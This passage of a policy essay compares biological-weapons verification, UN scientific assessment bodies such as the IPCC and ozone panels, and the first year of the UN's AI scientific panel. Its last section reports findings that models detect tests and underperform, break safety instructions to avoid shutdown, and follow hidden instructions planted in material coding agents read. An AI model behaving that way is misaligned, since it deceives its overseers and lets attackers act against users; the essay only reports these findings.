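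The American record is another reason to doubt that a UN text can substitute for national law. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that the treaty the United States wanted would have been stricter than US law. Congress had not banned either kind of cloning, and it did not ban either after the United States voted for the declaration.

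## The biological weapons ban and its missing inspectors

Unlike the cloning talks, the negotiations on biological weapons produced a treaty that the leading states have joined, but it has no inspectors to check whether they obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It has 189 parties, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Israel has not signed, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified.

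The parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. They may keep germs and toxins for protective or other peaceful purposes, in types and amounts that those purposes justify. A flask of anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory but illegal in a weapons programme, so an inspector would have to judge how its owner intends to use it.

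### Why the treaty has no inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968 because talks on chemical weapons, which armies valued more, had stalled. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered American stocks destroyed. His advisers thought the weapons were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. Since the United States was giving up biological weapons anyway, it lost little by accepting a treaty it could not verify.

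The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspections on its territory. In 1971 it stopped insisting that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, and the Soviet and US governments submitted matching drafts. The final treaty left out a British proposal to let the UN investigate alleged attacks.

States could still complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia used this procedure in 2022 to accuse the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained.

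### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, which hid weapons research behind work on vaccines and pesticides. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

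In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. American and Russian researchers then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Inspectors with access to hospital records and families could probably have found the same pattern in 1979.

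Western governments learned the scale of the programme from defectors, beginning with the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. When American and British officials visited four sites in January 1991, their hosts had removed much of the evidence and denied everything. The visitors still saw equipment and production capacity that made little sense for civilian work.

Signing the ban clearly did not restrain the Soviet Union, a leading state that wanted the weapons. The lack of inspection may also have encouraged the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed the United States had renounced biological weapons. No inspector could show Moscow otherwise, so its fear of being exploited gave it another reason to cheat.

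The convention may have done more to restrain other countries. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (Guthrie, 2026) credits it with a major part in preventing the spread of biological weapons that many commentators had feared. Guthrie knows the treaty well from reporting on its meetings for a civil society network, but the convention's effect is hard to separate from that of the doubts about military usefulness that led Nixon to give the weapons up.

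### Declarations, visits and investigations

The parties first tried sharing information voluntarily. Since 1987 they have been supposed to report every year on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks the reports. As of September 2025, the record for a single year was 113 reports, so about 40% of the parties filed nothing even in that year.

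In 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. Over the next two years the group examined 21 measures, including satellite images, interviews, laboratory samples and permanent monitoring of a plant. It concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some would help, especially in combination. For example, an audit might show that a plant had bought far more growth medium than its declared vaccine production needed.

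Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise with three main tools:

- **Declarations.** Each state would report its biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and certain work with dangerous agents.
- **Visits.** Inspectors from a new international organisation would visit randomly chosen declared sites to see whether the declarations were believable.
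- **Investigations.** A state that suspected a breach could ask for an investigation of a facility or a suspicious outbreak, with a council of member governments having a say in whether it went ahead.

The designers wanted to make cheating riskier and did not expect inspectors to find a bomb by chance. A government with a secret programme would have to either leave the site out of its declaration and risk a defector exposing the omission, or declare the site and keep up a cover story in front of visiting specialists.

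On 23 and 24 July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the negotiations supported finishing the protocol using Tóth's text, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The United States rejected it the next day.

### The American objections

Donald Mahley, who led the US delegation, gave the American reasons in detail in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He told the other governments that the United States could not support the text "even with changes", because its whole approach was wrong for biology.

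His main argument was about dual-use equipment, which has both peaceful and military uses. The chemical weapons treaty, in force since 1997, has inspectors, and Mahley argued that they could do their job because the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants. But almost any sizeable biological facility, he said, could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. He expected that states would declare a nearly arbitrary selection of these facilities and that inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection, mostly in countries that had large biotechnology industries and were unlikely to cheat.

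As a hypothetical example, suppose a country declares 500 sites and inspectors visit 50 of them a year. A weapons programme hidden at a declared site has a 10% chance of a visit in any year. If a visit exposes a well-disguised programme one time in five, the chance of detection is 2% a year, or about 18% over ten years. With a 2% chance of detection, the penalty for cheating would have to be more than 50 times the gain to deter a state in the earlier example of two states tempted to race. Inspectors would not visit a programme at an undeclared site.

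So Mahley was largely right that random visits would be poor at finding weapons. His argument is weaker against investigations, which start from a specific suspicion and don't depend on a complete list of sites. In 1995, for example, UN inspectors in Iraq found that the country could not account for about 17 tonnes of imported growth medium. In July of that year, after years of denial, Iraq admitted producing biological agents. But those inspectors had the Security Council's backing after Iraq had lost a war, and far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone.

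Mahley also warned that visits could expose commercial secrets. The layout of a production line can show how a company keeps its costs down, and a plant's capacity can show the size of its market. The draft let companies restrict what inspectors saw, but Mahley argued that using this right often would look suspicious. American drug companies shared the concern, particularly after Russian officials visited Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate agreement. The risk was real but hard to weigh, because Mahley did not estimate the likely losses and chemical companies were already accepting inspections.

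He had similar fears for American biodefence. Six weeks later The New York Times reported that the United States had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without explosives or live germs, to study the threat. The government considered the work defensive and therefore legal. Another state could easily have taken the work for a weapons programme, which is a reason both to want declarations and for a government to resist them.

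The third objection was that the protocol would create false confidence, because a cheating state could pass its visits and cite them as proof of innocence while other governments relaxed. This would have been a serious flaw if governments had treated a passed visit as conclusive. But they could have kept using their own intelligence, and the protocol would have given them a way to follow up on it.

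James Leonard, who had represented the United States when governments negotiated the convention, considered the draft imperfect but worth completing. He told Congress that month that "our interests would be served and our security enhanced" by it, as quoted in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). Leonard was comparing the draft with the existing convention, which had no inspectors, while Mahley compared it with the chemical treaty, a standard that any biological protocol would probably have failed to meet.

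The protocol might have failed even with American approval. Some delegations demanded an end to export controls on biological technology, which Washington would never have accepted, and others wanted definitions that could have narrowed the original ban. But few governments said they were relieved. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) lists the European Union, Russia, Brazil and Australia among those that expressed disappointment, while China and India made no separate statements. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference broke up without a result.

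### A new working group

Governments returned seriously to verification only in December 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and may propose legally binding measures. It meets for 15 days a year and decides by consensus.

It also had to recommend how to set up two new bodies, one to advise on science and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. Developing countries cared most about the second, so states treated the two as a package. In December 2024 the chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, proposed a special conference to create both in 2025. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, records only that one party objected. *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (Guthrie, 2024) identifies that party as Russia.

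The dispute was about two passages in the group's mandate. Russia in effect read them to mean that the group had to finish all seven topics before governments could create either body. The Italian diplomat who had presided over the 2022 conference said the text did not mean this. Russia, which has long called for a binding protocol, may have feared that others would lose interest in the remaining topics once they had the two bodies. *Fifth Session closure* (Guthrie, 2024) reports that Meyer told the meeting the bodies would now, at best, "be born old". A majority could have called a special conference anyway, and BWC rules permit voting, but the parties have never taken a vote and most are wary of starting.

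A year later the group again failed to finish. At the annual meeting that followed, the parties could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, according to the *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). The meeting was scheduled for three days, but they closed it on the first. Guthrie (2025) reports that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position.

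By the end of the August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the draft report. They had made less progress than that figure suggests, because agreement on each part lapses if they fail to agree on the whole, and the unresolved text included some of the hardest questions, such as sanctions and the role of consensus in the new bodies. Russia and Iran had raised most of the recent objections, but the United States also questioned references to legally binding verification and opposed funding from donors that are not parties to the convention, such as the European Union.

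The proposed science mechanism would have a Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee, whose experts would serve in a personal capacity, as the AI Panel's members do. The BWC has no director-general to choose these experts, so negotiators considered having the president of the review conference do it, according to Guthrie (2025), in *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details*. The Review Group would report to governments every year. At the August talks, nobody had settled what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, a problem familiar from the AI Panel.

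The compliance proposals are much more modest than the 2001 protocol. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) suggests a review of the yearly reports and a platform for voluntary transparency exercises, which it says are no substitute for verification. Its main proposal on verification is another working group, open to all parties. If the parties adopted every proposal, the convention would gain a source of scientific advice and more talks about inspection, but it would still have no inspectors.

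The group's tenth session, the last under its mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons easier to develop, while the convention still had no permanent science body and no way to verify compliance. In *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections*, Guthrie (2026) doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks if the session fails. Some delegates have already asked privately whether another forum might work better.

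### Four staff posts

The 2022 conference raised the convention's support unit from three posts to four. The unit organises meetings, collects the yearly reports and helps countries write laws. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million. That figure predates the fourth post and the additional meetings. Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017) reported that unpaid dues threatened to close the unit and cancel meetings that year.

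The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban has about 500 staff and a budget of more than €70 million a year, and it carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. A future BWC protocol would need an organisation closer to that size, although more money would not by itself give the current BWC unit the right to enter a laboratory.

### Looking inside a laboratory and a data centre

AI has the same dual-use problem as biology. A rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a medical model or one that helps people write cyberweapons. But published work on verifying AI agreements suggests that some rules on AI would be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons.

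| | Biological laboratory | AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Weapons work can fit in an ordinary building | Large sites need conspicuous power and cooling |
| Scarce input | Few; microbes multiply and most equipment is common | Advanced chips from a handful of manufacturers |
| Traces | Staff can destroy cultures and regrow them later | Chips could record what they compute, if designed to |
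| Secrets at risk | Strains and production methods | Model weights, training data and customers' data |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or secret data centres. Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data, need no permission from the suspected state. Others require inspectors at data centres or chip factories, or chips that report their location or use. A state that wanted to hide a large data centre would have to evade several of these methods at once.

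Inspectors cannot tell what chips are computing by looking at them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of every large training run, and inspectors would compare that record with fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The method is designed to keep the model and its data confidential, which would ease the kind of conflict over commercial secrets that troubled the BWC talks.

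Sampling works much better for chips than it would have under the protocol. If a country has 100,000 registered chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. This assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that every chip is on the register, so governments would have to track chips from the factory. Chips sold before tracking began could go unregistered, like Mahley's undeclared laboratories.

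These methods suit a limit on the computing power used in a training run, which inspectors can measure. A ban on models that could help someone build a biological weapon would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to test what each model can do. Once a model is trained, someone can copy its weights and run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. A limit on training would also cover fewer dangerous models over time if developers learned to build them with less computing power.

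Many of the technologies for verifying an AI agreement also still have to be built or tested against determined cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concludes that states could eventually check compliance through security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and information from staff, including whistleblowers. Whistleblowers need no new hardware, and people with inside knowledge exposed the Soviet programme. But a government that relies on them may wait as long as the West did, from 1972 to 1989.

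## The UN's scientific assessments of climate, ozone and biodiversity

The Panel gathers evidence and does not negotiate, so its closest relatives should be the expert bodies that assess climate change, the ozone layer and biodiversity. It is therefore fair to object that the record so far compares the Panel with the wrong bodies, such as the biological weapons talks, where governments fought over inspectors. Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations places the Panel in the same institutional lineage as the climate and biodiversity bodies.

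Most governments accept the science these bodies have produced, but the results differ widely. Countries have cut production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99%. Greenhouse gas emissions have risen by more than half since 1990, and governments fully met none of the 20 biodiversity targets they had set for 2020. These differences suggest that the quality of the science does not decide the outcome.

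### How the climate panel writes a report

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are governments, and it does no research of its own. In each assessment cycle, three groups of scientists review published work on the physical climate, on the effects of warming, and on ways to cut emissions. A shorter synthesis report follows. The first cycle took less than two years, and the sixth took more than seven.

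Governments agree on the outline of each report and nominate authors, who work unpaid. Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The 2021 report on the physical climate had 234 authors, who dealt with about 78,000 comments.

Governments then endorse the result at one of three levels (IPCC, 2024). They *accept* the long chapters as a whole, without discussing the wording. They *adopt* the synthesis report section by section. They *approve* each summary for policymakers line by line, with the authors present to make sure that every change matches the chapters.

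Governments fight hardest over the summaries because few officials read anything else. *The Politics of Approval*, a chapter on the approval sessions, traces how sentences from the summaries end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiations. In 2023 Finland wanted the summary of the synthesis report to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. IISD reports that the session ran 49 hours over schedule. The delay raised concerns about inclusivity because small delegations often cannot stay on.

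The process that causes these delays and omissions also makes it awkward for governments to reject the summary later, because they have argued over every sentence. Climate negotiators can then start from the same account of the problem, the second of the five kinds of influence set out earlier.

### From the 1990 report to a treaty

The IPCC published its first report in the summer of 1990. On 21 December, the General Assembly adopted the resolution *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1990) without a vote, setting up a committee to negotiate a climate convention. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992. The IPCC credits its report with "a decisive role" in creating the treaty.

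The dates fit that claim, but governments were already moving towards a treaty before the panel wrote its report. In 1988 the Assembly had asked the new panel to suggest elements for a possible convention. The report probably brought the talks forward and gave them a common factual basis.

The panel's assessment had less effect on what the climate treaty required. Its scientists calculated that keeping carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at its 1990 level would require cutting emissions from human activities by more than 60% immediately. The treaty aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level, but the United States opposed binding targets, and the treaty only asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

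The effect of a later report on national law is easier to trace. In 2018 the IPCC concluded that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by about 2050. The British government asked its official climate advisers to reconsider the national target in light of the report. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made it law in June 2019. However, Britain produces only about 1% of the world's emissions.

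### Accepted science and rising emissions

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN figures in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year since 2016. Warming will now pass 1.5°C, and keeping the excess as small as possible would require a 45% cut in emissions by 2035. Countries' pledges, if fully kept, would cut emissions by 11% to 15%. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that these pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century.

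Emissions would probably be even higher if the IPCC had never existed. Their growth has slowed, partly because solar panels and batteries have become cheap, and some of the subsidies that made them cheap came from governments that cited the IPCC's findings. Nobody can say how much of the slowdown is due to the IPCC.

Climate change is hard to address because it is a collaboration problem. A country that closes its coal plants pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. A government can accept every line of an IPCC summary and still find it cheaper to let others act first.

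### Why the ozone panels achieved more

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were widely used in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. In the late 1980s American officials estimated that, even if no other country followed, cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, mostly by preventing skin cancers. This matches the last version of the earlier example of two states tempted to race, in which restraint is the better choice whatever the other side does.

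The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. But its parties must review the controls at least every four years, using expert assessments. Three panels now supply these assessments, one on the science, one on environmental effects, and one on technology and economics. When the parties tighten the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, the change binds all of them within months, without each parliament having to ratify it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify.

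The first panels reported in 1989 that chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century even if every country obeyed the protocol. The *Noordwijk Declaration on Atmospheric Pollution and Climate Change*, which ministers issued that November, describes a plan to end CFC production and use in developed countries by 2000, with a decision due in London in 1990. The parties took that decision on schedule. In 1992, after another round of assessments, they brought the date forward to 1996.

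Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the technology panels. Their members included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who knew which uses they could replace, how soon and at what cost. Electronics makers, for instance, learned to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip cleaning, and some saved money.

A small number of chemical companies also made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. After further evidence of ozone loss, DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it could expect to earn money from substitutes. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1991 a fund paid developing countries' costs of switching.

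Outsiders can also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell again.

AI resembles the ozone case in having few leading developers, but it has no obvious substitute that would give companies the same profits and governments the same military advantages without the danger. Safeguards could serve as a substitute if they became cheap and barely reduced performance. The engineers on the ozone panels also had a reason to be frank, because their companies already expected a phase-out and needed to know how to manage it. AI developers face no such deadline, so their employees have less reason to reveal how much restraint their companies could afford.

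### The biodiversity panel

Scientists published a *Global Biodiversity Assessment* in 1995, and its main intended readers largely ignored it. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) explains that the parties to the biodiversity convention had little interest in the questions the scientists had chosen to answer.

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) in 2012. Its member governments choose the subjects of its assessments and approve the summaries line by line, as governments do at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). An assessment usually takes about three years.

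Its first big report, on bees and other pollinators, appeared in 2016. That December the parties to the biodiversity convention took up the report's findings, and a group of mostly European countries formed a coalition to draw up national pollinator strategies. The platform's 2019 global assessment warned that about a million species face extinction. Governments cited it in the non-binding framework of targets they agreed in Montreal in 2022.

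These are effects on agendas and texts. A 2019 independent review for the platform's members was positive about the assessments but found that the platform was weaker at helping governments use them. The review came too early to judge effects on nature itself. Evidence from before the platform existed suggests that uptake is also uneven. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) summarises Biermann's study of India, which found that global climate and biodiversity assessments had much less influence there than in developed countries.

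### Credible, relevant and fair

The two works just cited come from one research programme, based at Harvard, that compared assessments of subjects from acid rain to fisheries. Its main finding is that people use an assessment only if they see it as having three qualities:

- **Credibility.** The evidence and reasoning meet scientific standards.
- **Relevance** (the researchers call it salience). The findings bear on a decision the reader has to make, and arrive in time for it.
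- **Fairness** (they call it legitimacy). The process was unbiased and took account of the interests and views of those affected.

An assessment has to meet a minimum standard on all three, because more of one does not make up for a lack of another. The *Global Biodiversity Assessment* lacked relevance. The early IPCC had a fairness problem, since developing countries complained that few of their scientists took part. The same report can also seem fair to readers in Ottawa and one-sided to readers in Nairobi.

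Steps that strengthen one quality of an assessment often weaken another. Letting officials help choose the questions makes a report more relevant, but readers may suspect that politics has shaped the answers. Keeping officials out protects credibility, but the scientists may then address questions that matter little to policymakers.

The IPCC's member governments disagree about when to finish the three main reports of its seventh assessment cycle. Dozens of countries want all three done in time to inform the 2028 review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want a slower schedule. They say poorer countries need the time to publish research and review the drafts. Kari de Pryck, who studies the panel, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but also that some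 of the concerns about inclusion are legitimate.

In the IPCC's first six cycles, governments agreed on a timetable within two years. In the seventh, they have gone more than three years without agreeing on one. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that they narrowed the choice to four schedules at their October 2026 meeting. Two would finish the report on cutting emissions in the autumn of 2028, and the other two in 2029. On 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on the physical climate, said that work could go on, though "under very difficult conditions".

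Clark and colleagues set out to develop the theory's propositions, not to test them, and they found the three qualities necessary but not sufficient. Emissions rose even though the IPCC probably has more of all three than any other assessment body.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies and treaties. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists the IPCC, IPBES and the climate convention among them. It classes the IPCC and IPBES as non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded the IPCC. The Montreal Protocol and its panels are not on the list, perhaps partly because American companies make money from substitutes for the chemicals it restricts.

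Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part in the IPCC, so a country cannot formally resign from it. It can only stop attending, nominating authors and paying. The United States had already done so in 2025, when it missed a plenary meeting for the first time since 1988. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the US withdrawal calculates that the country had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions to the panel, about $67 million.

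American scientists are still writing chapters of the seventh-cycle reports, although their government has given up its say over the wording. Fifty-five authors work at American institutions. They were nominated through channels other than the government, and charities help pay for their travel. This is somewhat reassuring for the AI Panel, whose American members also serve without their government's support.

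### An IPCC for AI

People have proposed a climate-style panel for AI for years. Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The United States resisted, and in 2020 the panel became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser grouping that ran expert projects and never gained the IPCC's standing. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, who had both led technology companies, called for an independent body of experts to report regularly on what AI can do and how dangerous it is.

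*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) recommended dividing the work between institutions, with a broad assessment under the UN, which would have wide political support, and a separate expert-led report on the risks of advanced AI, which could move faster. The Panel and the International AI Safety Report now fill these two roles.

| | Who settles the final text | Main reports | Where the findings go |
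|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, line by line for summaries | Every five to eight years | Climate convention, Paris Agreement |
| Ozone panels | The experts | At least every four years | A treaty whose schedules the parties can tighten |
| IPBES | Governments, line by line for summaries | About three years each | Biodiversity convention |
| AI Panel | The experts | Every year | The Dialogue and the General Assembly |
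| International AI Safety Report | The experts | About every year, with updates between | AI summits, national governments |

The AI panel's members decide the wording of their own reports, so they avoid the bargaining with governments that removed the IPCC's line on fossil fuels. The ozone panels' record suggests that governments will not necessarily ignore findings they have not approved, since they acted quickly on the ozone reports without ever approving them line by line.

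Reporting every year helps the Panel stay relevant. A seven-year assessment begun in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, would have appeared in 2026. But speed leaves less time for review, and Oweke notes that the Panel's thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its main report. The faster schedule also gives scientists in poorer countries less time to publish work the Panel could use. India and Kenya make the same complaint at the IPCC.

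Company data are harder to deal with. Climate scientists can check temperature records from many independent sources, but much of what is known about the most capable AI systems comes from their developers, which choose what to test and publish. The Panel's members from American technology companies may know where the published evidence is thin, but may not be free to say so. Oweke adds that industry money has already skewed AI research towards commercial uses, so a faithful summary of the literature would be skewed too.

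The Panel's greatest weakness is that there is no treaty for its findings to inform. The ozone panels reported to governments that had to review their controls on a fixed date and could tighten them at the same meeting. The IPCC's first report went to an Assembly already considering a convention. The Panel's findings go to a two-day Dialogue that cannot make rules. Even a credible and fair finding can lack relevance, in the researchers' sense, if its readers have no decision it could change. National regulators make such decisions, so the Panel may have more effect through them than through the UN.

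### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has run slightly ahead of the Panel and gives a first indication of what quick, independent assessment can do. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has also chaired the Panel, leads it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. The more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content.

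An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, six months after the summit, and the first full report followed in January 2025. The IPCC finished its first report in 21 months, so an assessment body can work quickly when it is new. Shorter updates to the AI report came out in October and November 2025. The November update found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second full report appeared in February 2026, in time for a summit in India.

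The report is narrower than the Panel's mandate, covering only general-purpose AI and mainly its risks. It also has a narrower political base than the Panel, whose members were appointed by the General Assembly. Its natural readers are officials in the countries that nominated advisers, many of which already have staff working on AI safety. The Australian government, for example, republished the 2026 edition, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio accepts that division of labour, telling Transformer that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

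He has lost the formal support of the most important of those policymakers, the United States. It backed the first edition but declined to back the 2026 one, he told *Time*. The report set no binding limits on governments and no UN body oversaw it, so objections to binding limits or to UN control cannot explain the refusal. Washington seems to object more generally to international judgements on AI risk, and the Panel will meet the same resistance.

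The clearest sign that policymakers have used the reports comes from California. In June 2025 an expert group appointed by the state's governor drew on the first full report, including its classification of risks, when it advised on rules for the most capable models. That advice informed a transparency law that California passed in September. But the experts used many other sources, and some of them had also worked on the report. The law's main requirement, to publish a safety framework, also resembles what leading developers had promised in Seoul in May 2024, eight months before the first full report came out.

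## The first year of the AI panel and dialogue

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members over an American objection in February 2026. By November, 57 governments had voted against a resolution about the Panel and the Dialogue, including many that had welcomed the Panel in February.

### The vote on the members

Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Secretary-General's list of 40 names in the Assembly, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN account, the American delegate wanted the organisation to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* also quotes her as saying that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

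The Panel cannot regulate or dictate anything, so the objection makes little sense if taken literally. The United States was probably more worried about where a UN role in AI might lead. In 2025 it had voted against a resolution on military AI that "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" to global control of the technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. It had supported a similar text a year earlier, and in March 2024 the Assembly had adopted its first AI resolution, a US initiative, without a vote.

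Other governments wanted different things from the Panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, regretted the vote and asked for a fair say in how the world governs AI. China separately urged the Panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other states, stressed scientific excellence and independence. Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian member's links to state institutions, including a state-owned bank, might be a conflict of interest.

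The European and British requests matter more for AI risk, because a government is unlikely to restrain its own companies on the advice of experts it distrusts. But developing countries make up most of the Assembly, and the Panel will need their votes if the Assembly reviews its mandate in 2027. The Panel therefore has a political reason to give development as much attention as risk.

Despite American opposition, the Panel has two American members, as well as two Chinese members. The rules allow no more than two members of any nationality.

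### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members took office. Its 40 members affirm "broad" agreement with the findings, and none has to endorse every point. This helps them publish quickly, but readers can't tell which members doubted which findings.

The part on safety tests may be the most useful to governments concerned with risk. Companies largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results developers choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas drug and aircraft makers face independent assessment.

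The tests are also becoming harder to interpret. A model that has memorised published answers during training will look more capable than it is. Another may detect that it is being tested and score lower than it could, which makes it look less dangerous than it is. An official who sees only a score cannot tell which error affects it, or whether both do.

The report finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that evidence of agents violating their instructions is accumulating. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. One study the report cites found that the length of software tasks that leading agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, or grows about three- to eightfold in a year. In another study, attackers got coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding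 instructions in material the agents read.

The report also shows that few actors could reduce these dangers. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. The report is addressed to 193 governments, but companies in two countries mostly control the systems it describes.

Many of its other findings concern harms that are already happening. An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter their users have reinforced suicidal thinking in vulnerable people. The report also contrasts a relative fall of about 15% in the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI with Danish data that show almost no effect. It cites the difference as evidence that institutions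 matter. That is plausible, but the Danish data cover a broader group of workers, which weakens the comparison.

The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but its report comes close to doing so in places. It calls the shift to AI agents "a step change that demands action", and says that rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for who controls an agent. It also suggests that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI may help poorer countries. These statements are so general, however, that a government could agree with all of them and still not know whether to license models, require audits or leave the matter to the courts.

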